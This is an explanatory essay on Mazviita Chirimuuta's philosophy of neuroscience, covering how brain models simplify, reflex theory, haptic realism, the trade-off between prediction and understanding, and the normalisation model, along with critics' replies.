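# Mazviita Chirimuuta's influence on the philosophy of neuroscience and on debates about AI minds

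## Chirimuuta's account of how brain science simplifies

Mazviita Chirimuuta is a philosopher of science at the University of Edinburgh. She writes about what neuroscience's models leave out and how far they can support conclusions about the mind. She trained in vision science and was an associate professor at the University of Pittsburgh before she moved to Edinburgh in 2020, as the University of Edinburgh records. MIT Press published her book *The Brain Abstracted* in 2024. It won the Royal Institute of Philosophy's Nayef Al-Rodhan International Prize in Transdisciplinary Philosophy for 2024 and, in 2025, the Lakatos Award, a prize for philosophy of science, as The HPS Podcast's *Mazviita Chirimuuta on Simplification in Neuroscience* notes. Philosophers, neuroscientists and sceptics about AI minds have taken up the book's ideas or argued against them. Most of those ideas rest on the claim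 that brain research works by simplifying the brain.

### Neurons and models

The brain's best-known working parts are neurons, cells that carry electrical signals. In the textbook picture, a neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites. If these signals excite it enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down an output fibre called the axon. The spike makes the axon release chemicals across a tiny gap called the synapse, and these chemicals make the next neuron more or less likely to spike.

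Chirimuuta opens the book by challenging this picture. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a similar number of glia. Biologists long regarded glia as filler but now think they have functions of their own. The retina alone probably has 100 to 150 types of neuron. Dendrites produce spikes of their own, and a single synapse contains two or three thousand kinds of protein.

A computational model leaves out nearly all of this. It is a set of equations, or a program, that turns inputs into predicted responses. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a unit that sums its inputs and produces an output by a fixed rule, and they showed that small networks of such units could act as the logic gates of a digital computer. Artificial neural networks descend from this model. They are programs made of simple connected units, and training sets the strength of each connection.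 Chirimuuta (2024) writes in *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain* that these networks have been hugely successful as engineering, but she thinks it is an open question how much they reveal about brains. She quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's caution that McCulloch and Pitts had not shown that the nerve-cell functions they left out were inessential.

Philosophers of science distinguish two ways a model can depart from its object. Abstraction leaves something out, as when a physicist describes a falling body and ignores air resistance. Idealisation deliberately adds something false, as when a geneticist assumes an infinitely large breeding population. Chirimuuta keeps both terms but defines abstraction more broadly. For her, even a model of a falling body that included every force would be an abstraction, because mathematics applies only to things that people have agreed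 to treat as alike. She borrows an example from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who said that we can count fifty sheep in a flock only by ignoring the differences by which the shepherd tells them apart.

The puzzle behind the book came from Chirimuuta's doctoral work. As a student, she learned the theory that neurons early in the visual system act as filters, each responding only to stripes of a certain width and orientation. She helped test whether models of single neurons as simple filters could predict how people responded to ordinary black-and-white photographs. The results were mixed, but she was puzzled that such crude models had any hope of summing up the responses of a whole visual system.

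### From complexity to partial truth

The book first argues that the brain is hard to understand because of how its parts vary and interact, rather than how many it has. A grain of salt also has countless atoms, but they are of two kinds and sit in a regular lattice. Neurons differ from one another, and each changes over time because the brain keeps renewing its tissue and rewires itself as it learns. When an animal sees the same picture twice, its neurons respond differently each time; researchers usually average the differences away and call them noise. Each cortical neuron connects to around 10,000 others, so what one cell does depends heavily on what the rest are doing. Neurons also have intricate parts of their own, unlike the cogs of a clockwork toy, which are plain metal all the way through.

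Chirimuuta considers two explanations of why scientists prefer simple theories. The first, which she follows from Galileo and Leibniz to Einstein, is that nature itself is simple, so a simpler theory is more likely to be true. The second, from the physicist Pierre Duhem, is that our minds are weak, and we pick simple formulas because we can manage them. Chirimuuta sides with Duhem. She argues that the first explanation had some support when investigators believed in a Creator who favoured economy, but she finds little to justify it without such a Creator.

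The book describes three ways researchers make the brain manageable. The first, which Chirimuuta calls mathematisation, is to write equations. The second, which she calls reduction, is to work with cut-down versions of the brain, from anaesthetised cats to organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a dish). The third is to draw an analogy with something simpler that people have built, these days usually a computer. Her example of failing to simplify enough is the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro attempt to simulate a mammalian cortex realistically on a supercomputer. In her view, the scandal is that its researchers did not try hard enough to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones.

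These simplifications yield at best a partial truth. A model keeps the few features that suit some purpose, and a model for another purpose may keep different ones. Forgetting the omissions and taking the model for the brain is an error Chirimuuta calls misplaced concreteness, a phrase from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. In a précis of *The Brain Abstracted* for the Brains Blog, she imagines physicists who had only ever described free fall without air resistance. Their findings would not help people wondering how things float and glide. She calls that the worst case, and does not think neuroscience is in quite so bad a state. She is warning philosophers who draw conclusions about the mind directly from neuroscientists' models. Later in the book she makes the same criticism of the view that the brain is literally a computer, and of hopes for conscious machines.

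When Chirimuuta presented the argument at a workshop, the philosopher Oron Shagrir replied that every science simplifies. She agreed, but said the interesting question is which simplifications scientists choose and how radical they are. She distrusts those that neuroscientists import from physics, which developed through the study of much simpler objects.

That concession means that complexity alone cannot count against a model. A gas is very complicated at the level of molecules, yet its temperature still tells you a great deal. The neuroscientist Nima Dehghani has argued that the brain is similar, because its neurons are so interconnected that most fine detail makes no difference to the behaviour of the whole network. Chirimuuta agrees that adjusting individual neurons is a poor way to steer behaviour. But she replies that living systems, unlike physical ones, do not soon break down into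 uniform components, and that the cortex has no clean set of levels that would let anyone separate the small-scale processes from the large. This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the details matter in any given case, so Chirimuuta needs an example to show that they do.

### The reflex theory

Her example is reflex theory, which students of neuroscience no longer learn. In the 1830s physiologists discovered the spinal reflex arc. A stimulus excites a sensory nerve, the signal travels to the spinal cord, and another signal returns along a motor nerve and contracts a muscle, as in the knee jerk. By the early twentieth century many researchers hoped to explain the entire nervous system, and all behaviour, as chains of reflexes. Jacques Loeb pursued the idea in invertebrates. Ivan Pavlov extended it to learning. A dog salivates at food from birth, and after enough pairings of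 food with a ticking metronome, it also salivates at the metronome. The British physiologist Charles Sherrington never accepted that reflexes explain all of mental life, but he too treated them as the units that make up running and leaping.

To isolate reflexes, experimenters had to remove other influences. Sherrington worked on cats and dogs without a cerebral cortex, or without a head. Pavlov left his dogs' brains intact but shut the animals in an isolation chamber, because footsteps outside or a slamming door could ruin a result. The theory therefore had little room for how the rest of the animal, or its normal surroundings, might influence any single response.

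Reflex theory was still appealing because it joined behaviour and physiology in a single scheme, made a clear textbook diagram, and gave researchers something to measure. Sherrington conceded that the simple reflex was probably a fiction, since no part of the nervous system acts alone, but he found it convenient because it let him take a complex reaction apart and consider the pieces separately.

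Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, collects the objections that contemporaries raised to reflex theory. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein pointed out that the supposedly elementary reflexes were not constant. The knee jerk changes with posture and attention, and the patch of skin from which Sherrington could trigger a dog's scratching varied from day to day. Defenders attributed such variation to inhibition from elsewhere in the nervous system, often without independent evidence. Some explanations only renamed the behaviour, as when a dog's restlessness in confinement was attributed to a "freedom reflex". John Dewey had already objected in 1896 that the theory separates stimulus from response when sensing and moving depend on each other. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, writing in the 1940s, accepted that reflexes exist but regarded them as a special case that appears under particular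 conditions and does not explain the rest of behaviour.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner had an answer to these critics, and Chirimuuta accepts that it meets much of their criticism. He said that a reflex is a correlation an experimenter observes between a stimulus and a response, and that it is pointless to ask whether it exists apart from the experiment. On his view, artificial conditions are no objection if the aim is to control behaviour. Chirimuuta then holds the theory to that standard of control. Two of Skinner's former assistants, Keller and Marian Breland, set out to train animals of many species for commercial displays, but techniques that had worked in the laboratory failed outside it because instinctive behaviour kept interrupting the trained routines. The Brelands published an account of the animals' "misbehavior" in 1961.

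We cannot judge how often simplification misleads from one case that was chosen because it failed. Chirimuuta also acknowledges that she cannot say what effect the critics had on the theory's decline; the arrival of computers gave neuroscientists a different way to simplify. But the episode does suggest a way to test current work, which is to loosen the experimental conditions and see whether the result holds.

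She suspects that the old search for fixed elements continues. In 1986 Georgopoulos and colleagues proposed that each neuron in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, has a preferred direction. These directions proved unstable, sometimes changing from one trial to the next, and researchers looked for stability in whole populations of neurons instead. Gallego and colleagues reported such stable patterns across different movement tasks in 2017. Chirimuuta does not dispute their analysis, but she questions the assumption that whatever stays constant must be what explains the movement, because the changes might explain something too.

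### Putting the idea to work

In 2026 the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published a symposium on the book. *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, by the philosopher Philipp Haueis, summarises the commentaries, three of which deal with what simplification means for working scientists. Two of those three commentators, Nedah Nemati and Ida Momennejad, already knew Chirimuuta's project. In her acknowledgements, Chirimuuta thanks Nemati for reading draft material and lists a 2020 event that Momennejad helped to organise among the places where she tried out early versions.

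Nemati, who studies the methods of behavioural neuroscience, asks what separates a productive simplification from an unproductive one, a question that Chirimuuta's answer to Shagrir leaves open. According to Haueis's account of the commentary, the answer depends on the experiment and on what the project makes easy for researchers to think and do. A Skinner box (a cage in which an animal presses a lever for food) or a data-processing tool makes a simplification productive because it lets scientists proceed efficiently. The commentary's abstract, on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, adds that standardised tools and computing infrastructure affect which simplifications become entrenched. This is a good explanation of why some simplifications last. It is less clear whether it can be used to distinguish good ones from bad, since the Skinner box was efficient and the Brelands still ran into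 trouble.

Nicolás Hinrichs applies the warning to psychotherapy research. In hyperscanning, researchers record the brain activity of a therapist and a patient at the same time, and they treat synchrony between the two as an indicator of therapeutic success. Hinrichs worries that researchers will let a simple number replace the harder question of what happened between the two people at that moment. He proposes that researchers check the recordings against behaviour and against what both people experienced, use methods that can detect influence in either direction and with a delay, and relate each brief event to the course of the whole session. Of the three commentaries, this one applies the idea of misplaced concreteness most directly, and it extends the idea beyond the single brains that Chirimuuta wrote about.

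Momennejad, who works on memory, finds the mistake in her own field, computational neuroscience. Many models of intelligence assume that a system optimises something, for instance that it acts to collect as much reward as possible. According to Haueis, Momennejad warns that researchers in the field risk taking this assumption for a biological fact, when it simplifies what the brain does as a changing system that keeps itself in balance.

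In the same commentary, Momennejad objects that Chirimuuta underestimates how entangled philosophy and science are, since neuroscientists also study personhood and inherited their ideas about control from philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham. The objection bears most on the end of the book, where Chirimuuta advises philosophers to work independently of neuroscience when its idealisations would push them towards separating mind from body. If philosophers supplied some of those idealisations in the first place, that independence will be harder to achieve. The objection mostly doesn't affect the account of simplification, since Chirimuuta herself gives a similar history when she traces scientists' love of simplicity back to theology.

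### Do frameworks stay fixed?

Daniel Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, calls the book a landmark and agrees with much of it, but he disputes its picture of how neuroscience changes. Burnston uses "framework" to mean a set of research practices organised around a few key simplifications. He argues that Chirimuuta treats the content of each framework as fixed, so that a new one mostly replaces the old. He thinks frameworks also evolve and merge. For example, researchers who look for mechanisms need not believe in unchanging parts, because they can take a system apart by degrees and allow for context. Neuroscientists who talk about computation no longer mean only step-by-step algorithms; many now apply the word to continuous changes in activity across whole populations of neurons. Even the reflex survives in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs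 learn from reward, as Chirimuuta acknowledges.

She had answered part of this before the review appeared. Burnston had argued in an earlier paper that neuroscientists can divide the brain into parts without assuming that each part always does the same thing, since a part may have different functions in different contexts. Chirimuuta wrote in 2021 that an opponent could still say that a short list of functions massively underestimates how unstable the brain is, and that the list looks adequate only because of the conditions experimenters select. This worry is fair, and experiments in freer conditions can test it, but it does not address the historical point. Chirimuuta admits in the book that her study filters a far more varied science, and it seems to filter out borrowing between frameworks. This omission matters to her argument because, if neuroscientists can correct one framework with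 the help of another, they may be able to combine partial truths as well as exchange them, and their models could then describe the brain more accurately over time.

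## Do brain models describe the brain, and do they give understanding?

Even if neuroscientists can use one framework to correct another, Chirimuuta thinks there is no single true description of the brain for their models to converge on. What researchers learn about a brain depends partly on the brain, and partly on what they did to it and what they hoped to achieve. She calls this view haptic realism, from the word for active touch, and she set it out in 2016 in *Vision, Perspectivism, and Haptic Realism* before applying it to neuroscience.

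### Learning by touch

Chirimuuta criticizes standard scientific realism. Its defenders hold that the world has a definite structure that does not depend on anyone's mind, that scientific theories are true or false descriptions of it, and that the most successful theories are approximately true. Philosophers have mostly debated this view about things nobody can observe. In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, for instance, Zoe Drayson takes standard realism to be the claim that we have knowledge of the unobservable entities in our best-supported mature theories. That framing suits electrons better than neurons, which we can see under a microscope. So Chirimuuta asks instead whether a model can accurately describe the brain when it omits or distorts most of what is there.

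She begins her answer by comparing vision with touch. Looking at a peach seems to leave it alone, so vision encourages us to imagine a knower who observes the world without disturbing it. Touch does not allow that illusion, because we have to act on the peach, and we learn different things by pressing it to test its ripeness than by gripping it to pick it up. Similarly, researchers who hope to treat memory loss will describe the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, differently from researchers who want to build artificial agents. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta calls this view loosely Kantian. It holds that scientific knowledge comes from interaction between researchers and things, and that nobody can know things as they are apart from such interaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* notes that such neo-Kantian doubts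 are more common among philosophers of science today than the older idealism, which denies that there is an external world.

This does not mean that scientists invent their findings. The world limits which descriptions work, and most ways of describing the motor cortex would be useless to an engineer trying to move a robotic arm with its signals. Chirimuuta compares scientific findings to colours. A creature that sees a strawberry as red is not hallucinating, because the redness depends on the strawberry as well as on the creature's eyes.

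Formal idealism is the part of her view that concerns mathematical patterns. Suppose an artificial neural network accurately predicts activity in a monkey's visual system. A formal realist takes this as a sign that the network and the brain share a structure, and expects better networks to converge on the computations the brain performs. Chirimuuta (2022) compares this attitude to looking at nature through a clear window. A formal idealist thinks that what happens in the brain is vastly more complicated than the network, and that the modeller has given it a manageable order that was not there before. The same disagreement underlies the dispute over whether the brain literally computes.

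Chirimuuta does not ask scientists to adopt any of this. She suspects that belief in one absolute truth may even help them by giving them focus and conviction. She is writing for philosophers and anyone else who wants to know what we can learn about the world from neuroscience.

### The simple cell

The "simple cell" of the visual cortex is a good test of the view. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from anaesthetised cats, found neurons that responded to bars of light at a particular place and angle. In the standard model, each of these cells has a receptive field, the patch of the visual scene that affects it. Light in some parts of the patch excites the cell, and light in other parts inhibits it. The cell adds up these effects and converts the total into a rate of spikes:

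response = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each x is the amount of light at one point, each w is that point's weight (positive where light excites the cell, negative where it inhibits it), and g is a simple curve that turns the sum into a firing rate.

A realist would say that Hubel and Wiesel discovered a class of cells in the visual cortex that perform this sum, at least roughly. Someone who believed that science invents its objects would say that the class exists only in textbooks. Chirimuuta calls the simple cell an ideal pattern. As Haueis explains, ideal patterns are simplified analogies to brain processes, which scientists construct by interacting with brains in the laboratory, and Chirimuuta is agnostic about whether they represent anything in reality itself. Cells in the cortex do respond to bars, but the tidy type appears only after researchers have sedated the animal, chosen the stimuli,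 averaged many responses and ignored differences between cells. Burnston notes that critics of the simple-cell idea similarly complained that experimenters had found the cells mainly in anaesthetised or inactive animals.

### What realists can say in reply

Chirimuuta has two main arguments against the realist. One is that the brain is so complex that every model is a rigid caricature of a small part of it. A realist will answer that the model has isolated the part that matters. Chirimuuta replies that there are no good scientific grounds for saying so, because researchers keep finding more interactions that could be relevant. In her view, what counts as relevant depends on the researchers' aims.

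Drayson's commentary in the 2026 symposium challenges this. According to Haueis, she argues that a realist can accept highly convoluted theories and irregular models, as long as they provide knowledge of the mind-independent world. This seems right, because a messy brain is a problem for people who believe that nature is simple, and a realist need not believe that. Chirimuuta can respond that a theory convoluted enough to be true of the brain would be too convoluted for anyone to understand. But that is a limit on human understanding, and it leaves open whether such a theory could be true.

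Her other argument is that what neuroscientists describe is partly their own work, because they have to hold a phenomenon steady before they can describe it. Brains change with what the animal experiences in the laboratory, and neurons behave differently in a dish than in a living brain. Drayson replies that how people arrive at a claim is separate from what justifies it, a distinction philosophers of science often draw. Neuroscientists' interventions and practical goals may explain how they acquired their knowledge without showing that it falls short of the truth about the brain.

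Chirimuuta claims more than Drayson's distinction allows for. She thinks experimental handling changes the brain, so the finding concerns a brain under those conditions. A realist can agree with this too. If a cell in an anaesthetised cat responds to bars at a certain angle, that is a fact about the cell and the anaesthetic, whatever anyone thinks about it. The argument works against people who assume that a laboratory finding holds for brains in general, but it is less clear that it works against realism.

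Realists also make the well-known argument that the technological success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Chirimuuta replies that engineers usually succeed by stripping complexity away, so their success cannot show that a theory describes the world as it is.

Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues, also writing in the symposium, argue, as Haueis reports it, that "interaction" is a causal notion, so Chirimuuta has to say whether the causes depend on the mind. If they do not, we know at least something about the brain as it is. If they do, it is hard to see what resists the scientist's interventions. Constantinou and colleagues also find a tension in her treatment of neurons, which brains literally have in one sense but which are ideal patterns in another.

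She could answer part of this by distinguishing the tissue an electrode touches from the type researchers assign it to. That works for the simple cell, but less well for neurons in general, because she regards anatomists' classes of neuron as idealisations too, since no two neurons have exactly the same shape. She accepts that nobody can know the brain as it is apart from our simplifications, so she can say very little about what the scientist is touching. Burnston adds that she does not always observe this limit, since she states without qualification that the brain could not be a computer, which by her own account she could say only from within another simplifying framework.

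### Are there representations in the brain?

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron's activity represents something, such as an edge in the visual scene. Chirimuuta regards this as an analogy with public representations such as words and maps. A word can stand for a distant thing without anyone tracing the physical steps between them. Burnston explains that the analogy lets neuroscientists relate brain activity to distant objects while ignoring most of what happens in between. Chirimuuta takes no position on whether neural representations really exist.

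The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, agrees about the analogy but thinks this neutrality is a weakness. Chirimuuta grants that representations are extremely fruitful and appear in many successful explanations. Coelho Mollo takes this as a strong reason to believe in them cautiously, as idealised descriptions that still capture central features of cognition approximately well. Coelho Mollo also doubts that their main purpose is to simplify. Cognitive scientists want to explain how behaviour fits an animal's surroundings, so relations to distant objects are what they study, and the simplification is at best a welcome side effect.

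Chirimuuta replied that she had said something very similar about this last point. Her reason for staying neutral had little to do with realism. Many philosophers want to "naturalise" representation, which means explaining it through things like causal relations and biological functions, and she suspects them of accepting psychology's terms only if they fit into a supposedly more basic science. She could accept representations as real if philosophers treated them as explanatorily basic. "At heart, I am a realist!" she added. Coelho Mollo answered that naturalising need not be reductive, and that success and gross distortion can go together. By this point they mostly disagree about how the sciences relate to one another. Chirimuuta's willingness to accept representations on this condition is also hard to reconcile with a strict formal idealism, and it makes her view look more like a default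 caution about patterns in models.

In *Haptic Realism and Indigenous Ways of Knowing*, Tina Röck suggests that haptic realism could also make sense of indigenous knowledge, which people gain by engaging with a local environment for purposes other than control. Chirimuuta was sympathetic but wondered whether someone brought up in one way of thinking can truly adopt another.

### Prediction versus understanding

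Some parts of neuroscience now have the convoluted but accurate models that Drayson's realist could accept. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that gaining this accuracy means losing some understanding.

She borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. The simple-cell model passes, because anyone who knows it can see that more light in an excitatory region will produce more spikes. An oracle that supplied only correct predictions would fail.

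Her first case study is the motor cortex. Engineers who build brain-machine interfaces record from this area and use a program called a decoder to turn the signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. For nearly three decades they could use Georgopoulos and colleagues' population vector algorithm, which adds up the neurons' preferred directions and gives more weight to neurons that fire faster. If a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires rapidly and one whose preferred direction is left fires moderately, the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. The algorithm worked surprisingly well even though it falsely assumes that a typical neuron's firing follows a cosine curve around its preferred direction and that preferred directions are evenly spread.

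In 2006 Wu and colleagues introduced decoders with a Kalman filter, which reduces jitter by combining each new reading with an expectation of where the movement was heading. These decoders still assumed a linear relation between firing and movement. Sussillo and colleagues then trained a recurrent neural network, one with feedback loops, to convert recordings into movements without any hypothesis about what the neurons represent. It took less time to reach targets than the Kalman filter did, and it was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But its builders could not describe, even roughly, how it related firing to movement.

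Research on vision followed the same pattern. Simple-cell models predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on photographs of ordinary scenes. David Heeger's 1992 normalisation model used a relatively simple formula to add inhibition between cells with different preferences, but it too fell short on natural images. Convolutional neural networks, which brought breakthroughs in computer object recognition, do much better. In 2016, McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when the training images were only random flicker, the network made fairly good predictions for natural scenes. Cadena and colleagues reported in 2019 that their networks predicted responses in the primary visual cortex better than the best older models did.

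Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models were easier to understand. Researchers could draw a circuit that would behave as the equations required, they had stated their assumptions about what the neurons were doing, the output was roughly proportional to the input, and the function was written out explicitly. In a trained network, the function is implicit in the connection strengths. The network predicts well because it approximates a very complicated function, but that complexity also makes it hard to understand, so she expects the trade-off between prediction and understanding to last. Even if someone wrote the function out in full, it would have too many terms for anyone to see how changing one of them would affect the result. She expects the same problem wherever researchers want to predict a complicated system outside controlled conditions, though she does not extend the claim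 to every model in science.

Chirimuuta holds a non-factive account of understanding, on which explanations need not be true, or even approximately true, to give understanding. On this account, a false model can give more understanding than an accurate one, since a model that copied every feature of the brain would be as baffling as the brain. The population vector algorithm is a good example for her because researchers kept using it after they knew its assumptions were false. It also supports her reply to the miracle argument. But someone who thinks understanding requires truth could say that the algorithm helped because part of it was true. Many motor neurons fire more for some directions of movement than for others, and adding up their preferred directions gives a rough idea of where the arm will go.

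The paper's argument is in tension with formal idealism. It assumes that networks predict better because they come closer to the function the neurons actually compute. This is a formal realist assumption, and Chirimuuta says in a footnote that she criticises it elsewhere and grants it only for the purposes of the paper. Without it, the models that predict better can still be less intelligible, but the case studies no longer show that the intelligible models are further from the truth.

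### What changed in the book

*The Brain Abstracted* keeps the trade-off. In 2020 Chirimuuta rejected some neuroscientists' proposal to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control. Burnston reads the book as moving towards a similar view, by suggesting that predictive knowledge of observable patterns might be enough for understanding even when the model is unintelligible.

Chirimuuta's own summary is closer to a description of the field. She writes that modern science has always understood nature through artefacts, from specially bred laboratory animals to the picture of the heavens as a machine. Neuroscientists now use poorly understood networks as stand-ins for brains, and their explanatory goals are changing in response. In the book's preface, she calls it hubris to pursue interventions without even trying to understand what they alter. She seems to report the new goals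 without much enthusiasm.

Her position on explanation has changed more clearly. In the 2020 paper, she allowed that a network might explain a neuron's behaviour by some philosophers' standards, because it can show how the neuron would have responded to a different stimulus. But she held that it would not give understanding, because it could not show why the neuron computes this function and not another. By 2024, in an exchange with the philosopher Carrie Figdor, she was tying explanation to understanding outright.

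In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor asked why complexity should make a single unified theory of the brain impossible. Chirimuuta replied that she counts a theory as explanatory only if the best-qualified specialists could understand it. She thinks people cannot make sense of relationships in a space of more than about ten dimensions. Neuroscientists compress their data to fit within that limit. But the brain processes involved in a task probably have more dimensions, especially outside the laboratory, so we can have only partial theories. Figdor was not convinced that understanding should be a criterion for explanation. Chirimuuta answered that we cannot judge what counts as explanatory without considering scientists' goals and cognitive limits.

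If Figdor is right, the trade-off still holds for what people can follow, but it does not limit what neuroscience can explain. Even on Chirimuuta's terms, the ten-dimension limit applies to what someone can grasp at once, which leaves open how far scientists could get by understanding one part at a time and then connecting the parts.

### Can anyone understand the networks?

Burnston objects that Chirimuuta seems simply to assume that deep networks are unintelligible, despite many attempts to find shorter descriptions of them and map those onto the brain. This is a little unfair to the 2020 paper, which discusses efforts to reverse-engineer networks and accepts that they can produce interpretable hypotheses. But the paper's argument that the trade-off is permanent is only comparative. A network could always be harder to follow than a linear model and still become clear enough to understand.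 Scientists also wouldn't have to read every term of the full function if a shorter description kept most of its accuracy.

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the computational neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that some networks are already explanatory. They start from mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what a system does by its parts, their activities and their organisation. An existing test requires the parts of a model to correspond to parts of the mechanism. Their expanded version, 3M++, requires a description that is abstract but detailed enough to run, and it matches the model to a brain by the same principles researchers use to match one animal's brain to another's. It would be strange to require a model to match a brain neuron by neuron, since even two brains do not match that closely.

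In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins claim that a system becomes intelligible when we understand how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it. For a network trained to recognise objects, one of those factors is the task. If a brain and a network have to solve the same difficult problem, there may be few ways to do it, which would help explain why the brain works as it does.

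This is an answer to the question of why neurons compute one function and not another, which Chirimuuta said networks leave open. However, her case studies involve networks that researchers used purely for their mathematical power, fitting them to neural recordings. She set aside most of the work, including Yamins's, in which the network is supposed to resemble the visual system. A network fitted to recordings has no task except to match the data, so Cao and Yamins's answer does not apply to it. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, and the trade-off applies to less of neuroscience than the title of Chirimuuta's paper suggests. It is still an open question whether a shared task leaves so few solutions, and experiments could help to settle it.

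Neuroscientists have also begun to study artificial networks with the methods they use on brains. *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes researchers measuring what single units respond to, comparing patterns of activity across populations and disabling circuits. Its author doubts that these trends alone will help us understand neural systems, and argues that prediction cannot completely replace explanation.

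A result in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives some support to that caution. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, learned from simulated orbits to predict the movements of planets but did not recover the laws that govern them. The article compares this to the thousand years in which astronomers predicted those movements with epicycles, circles moving on circles. So accurate prediction can come without understanding, as Chirimuuta says. But orbits follow simple laws that people understand and that predict them very well, so nobody has to choose between prediction and understanding in this case. Her trade-off applies only where no such laws are available. That may be true of much of the brain, but not all of it. The article points out that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley captured the neuron's spike with four variables and a handful of parameters.

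## Computational explanation and whether the brain computes

Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the spike describes how a neuron's membrane lets more or less sodium and potassium through as its voltage changes, and how this produces the spike. It leaves out the channels that open and close in the membrane, because nobody had discovered them yet. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore regards the model as at best a "mechanism sketch", an incomplete explanation with gaps still to be filled. Chirimuuta (2014) argues in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* that some models leave out the mechanism without being incomplete, because they are meant to explain why a circuit behaves as it does.

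### Explaining why

Her main opponent is the philosopher David Kaplan, who proposed in 2011 that computational models should meet the same standard as other mechanistic explanations. A model meets this standard to the extent that its variables match the parts, activities and organisation of a mechanism, and its mathematical relations match the causal relations between the parts. Cao and Yamins later expanded this test. Kaplan allowed modellers to leave out details that they did not know or that made the calculations too difficult, but he thought that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better.

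Chirimuuta calls this the "more details the better" assumption and attributes it to Craver as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding it and says he has acknowledged that researchers often omit details for good practical reasons. This only partly answers Chirimuuta, who objects that mechanists treat omission as merely a practical convenience.

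Chirimuuta takes a distinction between three kinds of model from a textbook by Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott. Descriptive models record what neurons do, mechanistic models show how they do it, and interpretive models explain why. If neuroscientists had only descriptive and mechanistic models of the spike, they would know its shape and how the membrane generates it, but not that neurons use it to send information.

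### Normalisation

Her main example begins with an anomaly. A simple cell that prefers vertical bars responds less to a vertical bar when an experimenter lays a horizontal one across it. The weighted sum in the standard model of the simple cell cannot account for this. Heeger's 1992 normalisation model can, because it divides each neuron's drive (the excitation from its own input) by the pooled drive of the neurons around it. In the general form that Heeger and Matteo Carandini later used, the response is:

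R = γDⁿ / (σⁿ + ΣDₖⁿ)

D is the neuron's own drive, and the sum covers the drives of every neuron in the pool, including this one. γ sets the maximum response, σ sets how much drive it takes for the response to level off, and n sets how steeply the response rises. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 100, n is 2 and σ is 10. A neuron with a drive of 20 and silent neighbours has a response of 100 × 400 / (100 + 400), or 80. If one neighbour also has a drive of 20, the denominator grows to 900 and the response drops to about 44, although the neuron's own input has not changed. Doubling both drives raises the response only to about 48. The response therefore depends mostly on the neuron's share of the total activity.

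In 1994 Carandini and Heeger proposed that shunting inhibition was the mechanism for this. If so, a drug that blocks the inhibitory chemical GABA should have abolished the effect of the horizontal bar, but the effect survived. They later found evidence for a different mechanism. Other researchers found that the same equation fitted the retina, hearing, attention and the fruit fly's sense of smell, and that different circuits probably carry it out in different ways. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger were calling normalisation a canonical neural computation, a mathematical operation that describes the behaviour of many different brain circuits. They thought these circuits shared the computation but not necessarily the mechanism. Chirimuuta concludes that adding more biophysical detail to the model would hide what the circuits share.

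Chirimuuta compares this with physics, where very different materials behave alike near a phase transition and physicists can show mathematically why the molecular details hardly matter. Neuroscientists have no such derivation, so she explains the similarity by what the operation is good for.

In a photograph, neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so neurons that each signalled one point would repeat much of the same information. JPEG compression reduces this repetition, which makes the file smaller than a plain list of pixels. Horace Barlow suggested in 1961 that the early visual system does something similar, an idea now known as efficient coding. In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli used simulations to show that normalisation makes the responses of neurons in vision and hearing more independent of one another. On this account, circuits normalise because this lets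 their neurons transmit more information.

A mechanist could still say that the sum in the equation stands for inhibition, so the model describes a mechanism in outline. Chirimuuta offers a second example, the Gabor model, to block this reply. It describes a simple cell's receptive field as a wave that fades away from its centre, and none of the model's parameters refers to a part of a neuron or circuit. But in 1985 John Daugman pointed out that this shape gives the best possible compromise between locating a stimulus and measuring how fine its stripes are. The model can therefore help to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For instance, if the visual system needed only to locate things, its receptive fields should have another shape. Kaplan himself treats the ability to answer such questions as a mark of explanation.

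Efficient coding explanations do not specify the process that makes neurons efficient, and it is easy to invent a purpose for a trait after the fact. Chirimuuta says these explanations require only that comparing the brain with an optimal system is informative, not that the brain is optimal. She cites work by Martin Wainwright and colleagues, who found that the best way for neurons to reduce redundancy depends on the statistics of the images they receive, and that neurons can adapt to these statistics quickly. This is better evidence than a good fit between neurons and an optimal system alone, because it connects a change in the images to a change in the neurons.

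### How mechanists replied

Kaplan responded in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* that the argument from canonical neural computations rests on confusions about the scope of mechanistic explanation and about what follows when different mechanisms do the same thing. Variety in mechanisms does not rule out mechanistic explanation, since each circuit may have its own. But separate accounts of each circuit would not explain why so many circuits ended up doing the same thing, which is what Chirimuuta wants to know.

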